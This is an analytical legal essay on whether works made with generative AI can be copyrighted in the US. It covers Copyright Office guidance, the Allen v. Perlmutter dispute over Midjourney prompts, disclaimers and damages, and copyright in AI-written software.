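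Keirsey received a registration certificate after ten minutes of alterations, while Kashtanova wrote hundreds of prompts for *Zarya* and could not register the images. The difference in effort doesn't matter, because *Feist* rejected the idea that copyright is a reward for work. Keirsey could claim the decisions about what went into the picture and where, just as Kashtanova could claim those about the pages of the comic.

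His certificate therefore gives him only weak protection. Reproducing the whole picture would probably infringe, because it would also copy his arrangement, but reusing a single AI-generated element elsewhere would not.

### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), issued the day before the cheese registration, states that a human must have determined "sufficient expressive elements" of the output. Prompts alone do not meet this test.

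The U.S. Copyright Office starts from the rule that copyright protects expression and not ideas. It regards a prompt as instructions that convey ideas, which the AI system then expresses in its own way. A prompt can be long and original enough to be copyrighted as writing, but that copyright does not extend to a picture generated from it.

The report supports this with cases about people who hire others to do creative work. A customer who tells programmers what her software should do isn't its author, but a man who gave a printer specific directions for a composite map could be the map's author, because the printer only had to carry them out. Someone who delegates the work can be its author only if the process is "rote or mechanical transcription", and the Office found that image generators do much more than that.

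To illustrate, the Office gave Google's Gemini a prompt for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

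The experiment shows that a prompt leaves much of the picture unspecified, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. The Office used one prompt and one system, and didn't try to correct the picture. A user who noticed the hand could have asked Gemini to remove it.

In its report, the Office compares revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice. The user gets more pictures to choose from, but no more control over how the system makes them. The Office also agrees with commenters that choosing a single output is not a creative act, so picking the one she likes does not make her its author. It compares that choice to tending a "living garden", a reference to the wildflower case.

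The report also explains why photographers get a copyright so easily, which the government's brief does not. Some commenters had pointed to cameras left running for wild animals, and to Jackson Pollock, who could not know exactly where his paint would land. The Office replied that the issue is how much control a person has, not whether the outcome is predictable. Pollock chose the colors and layers and moved his own body to apply them, and the nature photographer chose the location, angle and exposure.

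This works well for Pollock, who executed every part of the painting, but less well for a lucky snapshot, whose photographer may have chosen little more than the moment. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, law professors who commented on the Office's questions, thought a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author.

The Office accepts that its conclusion could change. It wrote that better tools might one day give users enough control through prompts, but that systems which automatically rewrite and optimize prompts might give them less. The Department of Justice also qualified the finding a year after the report came out, telling the Supreme Court that it was based on "then-current technology".

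### A picture book

Suppose a writer makes a children's book about a lighthouse keeper. She writes the story and prompts an image generator for the sixteen inside pictures, which she chooses from many candidates and lays out with the text. For the front cover, she paints over a generated lighthouse by hand, adding the keeper, a boat and a bank of storm clouds. For the back cover, she only changes the sky in a generated picture from green to blue.

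On the form, she claims the text, her painting on the front cover, and the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and pictures. In the section for excluded material, she writes "artwork generated by artificial intelligence". If the Office agrees, the registration covers what she claimed but not the AI-generated artwork.

| Part of the book | What she did | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Wrote it | Yes |
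| Each inside picture | Wrote prompts and chose an output | No |
| Combination of text and pictures | Selected and arranged them | Yes, in the arrangement |
| Front cover | Painted over AI output | Only in what she painted |
| Back cover | Changed one color | No |

The back cover does not qualify for copyright because the officials in the webinar considered changing a background from green to blue too minor, even if a person does it.

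A publisher that reprinted the book would infringe her copyright in the story and the arrangement, but a company that used one inside picture in a calendar would not. If she had drawn the inside pictures in pencil and used the generator only to color them, she could have objected to the calendar, as long as her drawing was still visible in the finished picture.

### How many registrations

In June 2023 Kasunic said that the U.S. Copyright Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works known to contain generative AI material. By January 2025 it had registered "hundreds". The Office's filing in Colorado, dated 16 January 2026, put the number at "thousands". A week later, the Supreme Court brief quoted the earlier "hundreds" and added only that the number had continued to grow, although "thousands" would have supported Sauer's argument better.

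On 21 April 2026, Shira Perlmutter said that the Copyright Office had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works combining human and AI material (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*).

These registrations are enough to refute the claim that using AI disqualifies a work. They are still a very small share of all registrations, since the Office receives about half a million applications a year, and the count includes only works whose AI material the Office knows about. The count also doesn't show how much AI output anyone owns, because a novel with an AI-generated cover and *Zarya of the Dawn* each count as one registration.

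### Whether the disclaimer is a flat ban

Abbott tried to exploit this gap when he called the disclaimer effectively a per se rule. If he were right, the government's assurance would hold for whole works but never for their AI-generated parts.

He reached that conclusion partly by shortening the guidance, which he quotes as requiring a disclaimer for any AI-generated portion of a work. The original requires one only when the AI "determines the expressive elements of its output", not when a person does. For example, the Office registered Kashtanova's mask, which is part of an image that came out of a generator.

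Abbott's description is more accurate for material that people make by prompting alone. The Office says it decides each case on its facts, but it has also concluded that no prompt, however detailed, gives the user enough control over the output with the technology it examined. An applicant who contributed only prompts therefore faces a flat rule against registration, though the Office says it may revisit that rule.

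The form makes the rule look even more absolute than it is. Applicants must disclose AI material that would be copyrightable if a person had made it, regardless of how much control they had over it. Kasunic was just as blunt in the webinar, saying that "content generated by AI cannot" be protected. A careful applicant who followed that advice might disclaim material that she had in fact controlled. The guidance helps somewhat by letting applicants who are unsure simply state that the work contains AI material and leave the examiner to work out what to exclude.

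Abbott also complained that the policy is "entirely vague and ambiguous" about what a user must do to qualify. That is fair about edits and arrangements, since nobody could have predicted from the guidance that the Office would refuse the cheese picture in August and accept it in January. But the complaint fits poorly with his main charge that the Office refuses all AI-generated material, because such a rule would be clear to applicants.

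Kasunic acknowledged that courts are free to disagree with the Office's decisions. An applicant who believes she is the author of what her prompts produced can decline to disclaim it, then sue after the Office refuses registration. Jason Allen did that over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the prize-winning picture at issue in the Colorado case.

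## Whether prompts can make someone an author: Allen v. Perlmutter

In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a federal judge in Colorado has to consider whether a person who directs an image generator is the author of what it produces. Sauer said the justices could not decide that question in Thaler's case. Jason Allen named himself as the author of his picture and never told the Copyright Office that a machine made it on its own. The government answered him on 16 January 2026, a week before Sauer filed his brief, and asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial.

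### At least 624 prompts

"Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" depicts a scene from an imaginary opera. By Allen's account, as summarized in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers, he chose the colors, style and era, and asked the software for women in Victorian dresses performing opera, each in a space helmet. He then added a stage, an audience and a window onto the outside. The picture won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, which angered some artists. Hake and Robertson (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Copyright Protection for A.I.-Generated Art*, quote his response: "I won, and I didn't break any rules."

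The U.S. Copyright Office's court filing describes the process in more detail. Allen entered prompts in Midjourney "at least 624 times", and each time the software returned a grid of four images. He used the "variations" feature, which generates four more images similar in style and composition to one the user has picked. Once he had an image he found acceptable, he enlarged it in Midjourney, fixed cosmetic flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. The Photoshop and Gigapixel edits hardly changed the subjects, poses, composition or lighting.

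Allen applied for registration on 21 September 2022 without mentioning AI. The Office knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney, and an examiner asked him for his prompts. He refused, comparing disclosure to "explaining a magic trick", which seems less impressive once people know how it works. He told the examiner only what kinds of things his prompts covered, such as the type of scene, tone, colors and composition.

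This was probably Allen's most damaging decision. The judge can consider only what the Office had, so nobody can compare his last prompt with the picture, or his first prompt with his last. The government says he never claimed to the Office that he had specified the dresses or the background. If the fuller account appears only in his court papers, it may come too late, as Thaler's did.

### The offer he turned down

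The examiner accepted that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image and offered to consider registering the picture if he limited his claim to those additions. He declined, and the Office refused the application. It refused again both times he asked it to reconsider, because the picture contained more than a trivial amount of AI material that he would not disclaim.

In the Colorado case, the U.S. Copyright Office presents this as "a problem of his own making". It says that Allen "likely" could have registered the picture with a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards that it would have issued the certificate. In its final decision in 2023, the Office had said only that Allen could file a new application and explain why his changes amounted to authorship.

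The offer was also worth little to Allen, because a certificate would have covered his retouching but not the singers, the stage or the window, which are what anyone copying the picture would want. Blaszczyk argues that the Office's policy, despite its rhetoric, is not meant to stop the AI revolution in any meaningful way. The offer fits that reading, since Allen could probably have had a certificate for a picture made almost entirely by AI by filling in one more box on the form.

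Allen sued on 26 September 2024, and the case went to Judge William Martínez. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Allen's first lawyer asked to leave the case in April 2025 over unpaid bills, and Allen then hired Abbott, who was also representing Thaler. Abbott was therefore arguing for Thaler that a machine could be an author, while arguing for Allen that a machine was only his client's tool.

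### The comparison with cameras

Allen asked Martínez for a ruling on 25 August 2025. Much of his argument is about photography. The Supreme Court treated Sarony as the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because of the creative choices Sarony made, and Allen says he made the same kind of choices.

The government replies that Sarony posed a real man among real draperies and set the light himself, whereas Allen only described what he wanted. It relies on *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a 2008 case about digital car models decided by the appeals court that covers Colorado. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the opinion that a photographer's copyright extends to decisions about things like pose, background and lighting.

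One of Sarony's contributions does resemble a prompt. The trial court credited him with "suggesting and evoking the desired expression", which Wilde then produced. (Allen also cites a scholar's claim that assistants staged the scene and operated the camera, but the Court did not consider that.) Still, Sarony directly controlled the rest of the scene, and nothing Allen told the Office shows that he had comparable control over his own.

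Allen's argument from ordinary photographers is better than his argument from Sarony. He says that no court has denied a photographer copyright for having too little control over the result. Friedmann (2025), a law professor in Shenzhen, similarly argues that painters and photographers often don't have to meet the standard the Office sets for AI images.

The government's answer comes from *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a 2013 case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his back outside a church. The photographer had no copyright in their pose, their clothes or the church, so photographers also get protection only for what they contribute. That is true, but Harney still had a copyright in his photograph, and the Copyright Office does not ask photographers to disclaim the things they photograph. The government could say that anyone can see which parts of a photograph the photographer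 did not make, while nobody can tell by looking which parts of Allen's picture Midjourney made. That would justify the disclaimer, but it would not explain why choosing a moment and an angle makes someone an author when choosing a scene, a palette and a composition does not.

Edward Lee, a law professor, filed an amicus brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* reports that Lee surveyed the constitutional and legislative history and concluded that the Copyright Office's refusal contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent. He also accused the Office of dismissing copyright law's tradition of accommodating new technologies and "new methods for people to create". Thaler made a similar appeal to history and met the objection that new tools had never before meant a new kind of author. That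 objection doesn't apply to Lee's argument, because Allen is human.

Lee told the court it would be the first to review the Office's test for works made by prompting, which is why both sides argue so much by analogy.

### A low threshold and a lot of work

Allen also relies on the low threshold of creativity in *Feist*. In his motion, quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), he says that nobody could call the picture "garden variety", since it "literally won a state art competition".

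The Copyright Office disputes only that the creativity in the Midjourney image came from Allen, and his prize doesn't help show that it did.

The number of prompts doesn't help Allen either if he offers it as a measure of effort, because under *Feist* effort does not earn copyright. The government makes this point at length, quoting Gorsuch's remark in *Meshwerks* that courts look "only at the final product, not the process". The quotation is awkward for the government because its own case is about process. The Copyright Office asked how Allen made the picture and refused to register it because of the answer.

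Allen's more promising claim is that his prompts show he directed the image. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* explains that he denies relying on chance and says each prompt was a deliberate step toward an image in his mind. The government responds in a footnote that nothing in the record suggests his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. It says that at each stage he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

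The footnote doesn't account for the variations feature, which the same filing describes a few pages earlier. When Allen picked an image and asked for variations, his choice shaped the next four images. He could also learn from each result and change his wording, even if the software remembered nothing. This shows that he influenced the picture, but not how much of it he determined. The best evidence of that was the prompts he withheld.

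### Ideas and expression

The government mainly argues, as the Office did in its 2025 report, that Allen's prompts supplied only ideas and Midjourney supplied the expression. It points out that Allen said in his own motion that he "refined this idea over 600 times". Asking for the Renaissance style, for example, supplies only an idea, which can be painted in countless ways.

It compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), an appeals court held that a builder was not an author of architectural drawings even though he had given the draftsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan and approved the result.

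In a footnote, the government overstates these cases when it says that "even detailed suggestions and directions" do not make someone an author. The government also cites the composite map case, where detailed directions could be enough because the printer added nothing of substance. A long prompt is therefore not enough by itself, but a prompt that left little to the software might be.

Allen's position also differs from the builder's. In *M.G.B. Homes*, a draftsman could be the author, so the court was deciding who owned the drawings. If Allen is not the author of the Midjourney image, nobody is. The commission cases are therefore unhelpful to someone who thinks copyright should go to whichever human contributed most. But the government's reading is closer to what the courts said, since they rejected the client's claim because the client had contributed only ideas.

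### Rabbits, owls and a party with no cake

Whether prompts can do more than convey ideas depends partly on how the software works. The U.S. Copyright Office relies on Midjourney's instructions to users, in which the company advises short, simple prompts and warns that the system "does not understand grammar, sentence structure, or words like humans". A prompt for a party with "no cake" will probably produce an image that includes a cake. Midjourney also tells users that "anything you leave out will be randomized".

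The government then goes through prompts and pictures from the record:

- "White bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four different rabbits. Several had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.
- "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green ceramic owls, with different shapes, shades and eye colors.
- A much longer prompt, from the file on *Zarya of the Dawn*, asked for a hologram of an elderly woman named Raya inside a *Star Trek* spaceship. The woman in the picture was not elderly, and the ship was a generic science-fiction interior with a viewscreen that the prompt had not requested.

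These examples are good evidence that Midjourney ignored some instructions and filled in whatever the user left open. But a three-word prompt obviously leaves an owl's eyes undecided, and none of these prompts were Allen's. The examples also show what the software did with a single prompt, while Allen says he corrected it hundreds of times. The government's better point is that any written description of so complex a picture, however Allen worded it, would omit important details that Midjourney then had to supply.

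Allen may still have contributed some expression. If he specified the helmets, the dresses and the position of the window, he might have a claim to that combination, even though Midjourney drew each part. He argues in his motion that "at least some" of the work reflects his creative decisions. But he asked the Office to register the entire picture, and a claim to part of it is a reason to limit the application, as the examiner had suggested.

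### Adopting what the machine produced

As another answer to the randomness, Allen, like Thaler, cites *Alfred Bell* for the rule that artists can adopt accidents as their own. This time the government's lawyers responded.

They say the randomness only indicates how much of the expression came from Midjourney and doesn't itself disqualify the picture. They add that the passage about a clap of thunder was not necessary to the decision in *Alfred Bell*, and that it concerned an engraver whose own hand slipped. On their reading, an artist can adopt her own accident but not someone else's work. In its 2025 report, the Office had already rejected what it calls "authorship by adoption," reasoning that a user who revises a prompt and accepts the result is accepting the system's interpretation.

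Allen partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. He would have to show that he did more than pick. The comparison is imperfect, because Allen had some influence on what Midjourney offered him, while a beachcomber has none on which shells wash up. But *Alfred Bell* does not help him show that he did more than pick, because it protects accidents in a work someone is already making, and whether Allen was making the image is in dispute.

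### How much the judge owes the Office

After *Loper Bright*, Martínez must interpret the Copyright Act himself. The government accepts this but argues that applying a settled legal standard to the facts is different. It says he must uphold the Office's findings, even if he would have decided otherwise, if they rest on "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

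That is a fair description of how courts treat an agency's findings about how Midjourney responds to prompts. It is less convincing as a description of the whole dispute, because the parties disagree about the standard too. The government says an author must "conceive and execute" the expressive elements of a work. Allen says the Office invented that test out of a Register's musings from 1965. (The government's lawyers in Colorado quote the Register's sentence correctly, unlike Sauer's brief.)

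The government also cites a 1983 decision that deferred to the Register on both "the interpretation of the law" and its application. The deference on interpretation is very unlikely to still be good law after *Loper Bright*.

Battat (2026) proposes treating authorship as a mixed question, as courts do with fair use. Courts would consider how much a person contributed, but a judge would decide whether those facts make the person an author. Martínez could then defer to the Office about the rabbits and owls and still reject its view of how much control an author needs. This division seems the most sensible. It would also deny the government deference on the issue that matters most to other artists.

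### What newer image tools change

The U.S. Copyright Office says in a footnote that the case does not concern models released from early 2025 onward, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. It cites "No elephants", a March 2025 article by Ethan Mollick, a business professor. The title refers to older systems' tendency to draw an elephant when someone asked for a room without one, the same failing that led to Midjourney's unwanted cake.

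The footnote is a significant concession because much of the government's evidence concerns software that ignored instructions and started over each time. How much newer tools weaken that evidence depends on what they let users do.

The government argues that if one prompt yields twelve different owls, the person who wrote it cannot have determined what the owl looks like. Software that returned the same owl every time would defeat that argument, but the user still would not have chosen the owl's shape or eye color. Repeatable results therefore help a user's claim to authorship less than one might expect.

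Reference images help a user claim copyright if the reference is the user's own work and remains visible in the result, as Kashtanova's drawing did in "Rose Enigma". A reference that supplies only a style doesn't give the user any copyright. Region editing can also give the user a copyright in the arrangement, even if not in the individual parts, as the American cheese picture showed.

Editing by conversation is the most serious challenge to the Office's view of prompts. A user can tell the software to lower the rabbit's ears and leave everything else alone, then move the rabbit to the left, then replace the rainbow. She is still giving instructions, as a client does when asking a painter for repeated changes. But each correction leaves less for the software to determine, and after enough of them her position begins to resemble that of the man who directed the printer. It becomes harder to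 say that she contributed only the idea of a happy rabbit. She would have a good claim to the elements she specified this way, but not to the fur or the light if she never mentioned them.

None of this helps Allen much, since he made his picture with Midjourney as it was in 2022. But it limits what the government can gain from his case, because a finding that his prompts did not control Midjourney would have little bearing on someone using a tool that follows corrections.

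### What a ruling would decide

No ruling was known as of early December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as still pending on 28 May.

If Martínez rules for the government, the refusal stands. Allen could still apply again with a disclaimer and try to register his retouching. The effect on everyone else would depend on the judge's reasons. He might agree that prompts can convey only ideas, which would give the Office its first court ruling supporting that view. Or he might hold only that the Office reached a reasonable conclusion about an applicant who would not show it his prompts. An artist who kept her prompts and disclosed them could then argue that her case was different.

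The judge would find it hard to decide the case on the disclaimer alone. The government says Allen conceded that issue by barely discussing it, but Allen has to disclaim the Midjourney image only if he is not its author.

If Allen wins, he will probably not get a certificate straight away. His complaint asks the court to order the Office to register the picture, but the government cites several cases holding that courts cannot do this. The usual remedy is to send the application back for "renewed consideration". If the judge found that the Office had demanded too much control, it would have to reconsider the picture under a more generous test, and its guidance on prompts would be hard to defend. If the judge found only that the Office had explained its refusal badly, it could refuse again with better reasons.

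Either side could appeal to the Tenth Circuit, whose decision would bind federal trial courts in Colorado and five other states. A win for Allen there would not conflict with Millett's opinion in Thaler's case, because she declined to say how much a person has to contribute. The Supreme Court would still have no disagreement between appeals courts to resolve unless another circuit sided with the Office on prompts.

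## What happens to works that have no copyright

A work with no copyright is in the public domain. Anyone may copy, change or sell it, and the person who generated it has no infringement claim against them. This already applies to all of "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". If the Colorado court accepts the government's view of prompts, it will also apply to the singers and the stage that Midjourney generated for Allen.

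Copying a work that has no copyright doesn't make the copier its owner. *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes how, after a video by an AI artist called Antrofrog went viral, people announced that they would "steal" the video's character and make it theirs. If a machine designed the character, they can reuse it, but they can't stop others from doing the same.

Copiers may also be wrong to assume that a character in an AI video has no copyright. Guadamuz suspects that many such characters would qualify, because artists created them by traditional methods and used AI only to animate them. A copier usually can't tell how a character was made from the video, or from the short disclaimer on a registration certificate.

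### Damages for a copied picture

Under section 504 of the Copyright Act, a copyright owner who wins an infringement suit can choose either her actual losses and the infringer's profits or statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss. Statutory damages normally run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. They are available only to an owner who registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication.

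Suppose the writer of the picture book about the lighthouse keeper registered it the day it came out and disclaimed the AI artwork. The table compares the range she could win from a willful copier with what she could win if she had drawn everything herself.

| What the copier takes | If she had drawn everything | With the AI artwork |
|---|---|---|
| The whole book | $750 to $150,000 | $750 to $150,000 |
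| Twelve inside pictures, for a calendar | $750 to $150,000 | Nothing |
| The boat and clouds she painted on the front cover | $750 to $150,000 | $750 to $150,000 |

She loses one award of statutory damages over the calendar, not twelve, because section 504 treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. She also loses the chance to get a court order stopping sales and to recover her lawyers' fees. She might argue that the calendar copied her selection of pictures, but she mainly selected and arranged pictures together with text, and the calendar has no text.

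The range of statutory damages stays the same for the whole book because the reprint includes her story, and section 504 doesn't divide those damages between the parts she wrote and the parts she didn't. A judge could still choose a lower figure within the range. If she claimed the publisher's profits instead, the publisher could keep any share it proved came from the pictures.

As of early December 2026, no known US ruling had rejected an infringement claim because a machine had made the copied part. Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For* describes *Vedros*, one of two recent cases that came close to the issue. The defendant argued that the work it had copied could have been produced by AI. The court ruled for Vedros, observing that by this logic copyright would cover only works that no human or machine could recreate. The ruling fits the human-authorship requirement,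 which concerns who made a work, regardless of who else could have made it.

The other case was a suit against OpenAI over AI models and content that the plaintiff claimed to have developed. It failed before the court reached the merits, according to Internet Cases' *Infringement case against OpenAI failed because there was no copyright registration*. The suits that depend on authorship are against the Copyright Office. One is Allen's. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports another, which Sahni, the applicant for "Suryast", filed in California on 8 May 2026.

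### Contracts, secrets and trademarks

A contract can restrict copying even when no copyright exists. An image library can make its customers promise not to resell its AI pictures, and sue a customer who does. But if a customer posts a picture online, the contract doesn't bind a stranger who copies it, whereas a copyright would bind both of them. An exclusive license to an AI picture is therefore worth little, because the seller can't exclude anyone else.

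Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and it doesn't require a human author. It is useless for a published picture, but it suits source code that runs only on a company's own servers. It doesn't stop a rival from working out the same information independently, and a leak can end the protection. Thomsons' *Beyond Copyright* (2026), which discusses Australian law, warns that confidentiality is largely lost even when the owner published the material by accident.

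Trademark law protects the signs that buyers use to recognize a seller. A machine-made drawing of a lighthouse keeper, for example, could become the logo for a line of children's books. The publisher could then stop competitors from using the drawing in a way that misled buyers about whose books they were, but could not stop people from merely copying it. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to let a company use trademark law as a substitute for an expired copyright.

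### What an applicant risks by hiding AI

The picture book's author could have applied without disclosing that the artwork was AI-generated. The Copyright Office would probably have taken her word and issued a certificate that also covered the inside pictures, and the calendar company might have paid her to settle.

To defeat a copyright registration certificate in court under section 411(b), a defendant must show that the registrant knew it was inaccurate and that the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known. The Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* explains that when a party alleges this, the judge must ask the Register of Copyrights whether the inaccuracy would have led to refusal.

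The first condition favors applicants. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) cites *Unicolors v. H&M*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision that required "actual, subjective" knowledge of the inaccuracy. The Court held that an honest mistake about either the law or the facts can excuse an applicant. Someone who sincerely believes that her prompts made her the author might therefore keep her certificate, although she would be less credible if she had read the Office's guidance. The second condition is easier for a defendant to meet, since the Office refused Allen's application for this reason.

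If the certificate is ruled invalid, she loses her claim to the pictures. She still owns the copyright in her story, but she would need a new registration to sue over it, and that would come too late for statutory damages against a publisher that had already reprinted the book. By claiming pictures she didn't draw, she would have risked up to $150,000 in damages for her own writing. Knowingly lying about an important fact on the form is also a crime, though the maximum fine is only $2,500, according to Chauvet and Mottahed.

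Abbott's old complaint that the rule rewards concealment is therefore strongest for works made entirely by machine. The person who generated such a work has no human-authored part to lose, and she gets nothing unless she lies, in which case she gets a certificate that may work until someone investigates. A defendant facing a large award has good reason to investigate and can demand her prompts and files during the lawsuit, but many disputes settle before that stage.

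Nobody has measured how often applicants conceal AI use. Tech Jack Solutions, citing the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), reports that Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the Copyright Office had registered over 7,000 claims with disclaimed AI material. At half a million applications a year, that is less than half of one percent of those filed since the March 2023 guidance, which is very low given how common AI tools became in that period. Some applicants who used AI didn't have to mention it, because they used it only trivially or for brainstorming, but others probably concealed it.

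Court referrals provide little more information. The Copyright Office lists 44 replies to judges under section 411(b) from 2009 to April 2026, and only 14 of them came after the guidance. The replies don't necessarily involve AI; one of the latest, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026), is about a builder's twenty-page brochure.

### Software that AI writes

Software companies have far more at stake than illustrators. According to figures Guadamuz collects, Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman says the share at his company is about 80%. Both companies sell AI, and it is unclear what either counts as AI-written code. Another report estimates that AI writes about 50% of new code. A widely quoted figure of 92.6% is the share of developers who use an AI assistant at least once a month, and it doesn't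 measure how much code the assistant writes.

In *The End of Software Copyright*, a paper from November 2026, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues that none of this code can be copyrighted. The abstract, which Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026) reprints, allows for three possibilities:

- The AI tool reproduces someone else's proprietary code. The user then has no copyright even in original parts that are mixed up with the infringing ones.
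- The tool reproduces open-source code, which its authors let others use on stated conditions. Most such licenses are "viral", Lemley writes, so the user has agreed to open her own code to copying, even if she didn't know.
- The tool writes new code, which has no human author.

The first step is overstated because section 103(a) of the Act withholds protection only from the parts of a work that use other people's material unlawfully, so one stolen function doesn't strip a whole program of copyright. The second is overstated because having to license a copyright is different from losing it. Someone who unknowingly breaks an open-source license may be infringing copyright, but it is doubtful that she has agreed to anything, and popular licenses such as the MIT license don't require users to make their own code open source.

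Lemley's third possibility is a simplified version of the human-authorship requirement. It holds for vibe coding, in which an AI agent builds a program from a one-line request. It does not account for a programmer who writes some modules herself and substantially rewrites others, and whose work the Copyright Office would register.

Edward Lee, who supported Allen in Colorado, finds in *Vibe Coding Authorship* (2026) that even vibe coders can get some protection for how they select and arrange what the AI produces. He concedes that such a copyright is thin and would stop only near-identical copies. But software copyright was already fairly thin. Samuelson, in *The Scope of Software Copyrights Revisited* (2026), describes how courts came to filter out the unprotectable elements of programs and allow some copying as fair use.

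A leak in March 2026 gave an early indication of what companies could lose. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, people used AI to rewrite the program and posted their versions within 48 hours. Anthropic's takedown notices got direct copies removed, but not the rewritten versions.

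Even its claim to the direct copies is uncertain. The tool's creator had said that Claude Code wrote all of the code and that he hadn't edited "a single line since November". Code from before then may have had human authors. The takedowns don't settle ownership, because websites usually remove material after a notice, without a court deciding whether anyone owns it. No court has decided whether a rewritten version counts as independent work when the AI system had the original as input.

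Software companies face a different threat from programs that copy what theirs do. The developer Brandon Thomas used Claude to build free replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. Adobe's difficulty doesn't depend on who wrote Photoshop. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* treats this as the end of copyright for all software, but copyright has never covered a program's functions. Competitors could always imitate them by writing their own code, and AI has made that much cheaper.

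The human-authorship requirement affects whether Thomas holds any copyright in his apps. He describes them as "clean-room" versions, built without copying Adobe's code, and he released them under open-source licenses. Guadamuz (2026) notes in *Recreating Adobe* that nobody yet knows how much of the code Claude generated and how much Thomas directed. If Claude made all the expressive choices, Thomas has no copyright to license, and users can ignore his license conditions.

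A lack of copyright would matter little to Thomas, whose licenses impose almost no conditions. It matters a great deal to projects that use copyleft licenses, which rely on copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. The Free Software Foundation Europe, in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), calls copyright a "foundational pillar" of free software's legal framework. Asay, in *Artificial Code* (2026), fears that if open-source software declines, AI systems will lose the material they learn from. A speaker at an April 2026 conference thought that companies might turn to trade secrets and possibly patents, leaving software more closed (*Panel 5*, 2026).

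To adapt, companies are documenting what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. Keeping these records makes sense even for a company that never registers its code, because in a lawsuit it would need to show that a person wrote the lines a competitor took.

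### Does the rule discourage investment?

Thaler and his supporters argued that leaving these works without copyright is bad policy. In his petition, Thaler said the refusal had a "chilling effect" on anyone thinking of using AI creatively. Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, warned that free riders would exploit other people's investments and that cautious companies might move to countries that protect AI output. Sauer barely engaged with the argument, since he only had to persuade the Court to decline the case.

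The professors cite figures showing that copyright industries contributed $3.37 trillion to the US economy in 2023, that 78% of respondents to a McKinsey survey used AI in at least one business function, and that 89% of small businesses use AI to automate tasks. None of these figures compares investment with and without copyright. The two figures on AI use suggest that businesses took up AI quickly while the Office was refusing to protect its output, which counts against the claim that the refusal deters them. Thaler's prediction that most commercial works would soon rely on AI counts against his argument in the same way.

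Rapid adoption doesn't prove that the rule is harmless. Companies might have invested more with copyright protection, and some may not know what they are giving up. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* (2026) says that businesses are sacrificing copyright for speed "knowingly or not".

The professors also cite research that uncertainty drives entrepreneurs out of markets. This supports having a clear rule, but a clear rule against protection would reduce uncertainty just as much as one in favor. They weaken their case further by telling the Court that there appears to be no instance of US copyright protection for a work made using AI, when the Copyright Office had already registered hundreds.

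In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office considered creating a new right for AI output and rejected it. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office reasoned that AI developers already have patents, trade secrets and copyright in their software, as well as outside funding and the advantage of being first. The Office also worried that a large volume of AI material would harm human authors. The Library of Congress (2025) reports that the vast majority of people who commented on copyrightability thought existing law was adequate, though the commenters were not a representative sample.

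The Office's list of incentives answers the argument about building AI systems better than the argument about using them. A studio that spends heavily on an AI-generated film gains nothing from patents held by the company whose software it rents. One incentive on the list, copyright in AI companies' software, is also shrinking because those companies now use AI to write that software.

The Office's answer about disability has a similar gap. The professors mention Sean Aaberg, a board-game artist who used generative AI to continue his career after a stroke. The Office replied that copyright remains available when people use AI as an assistive tool to express themselves. That helps an artist who can draw a rough sketch or rearrange the output, but not one who can only speak prompts, and the professors had such artists in mind too.

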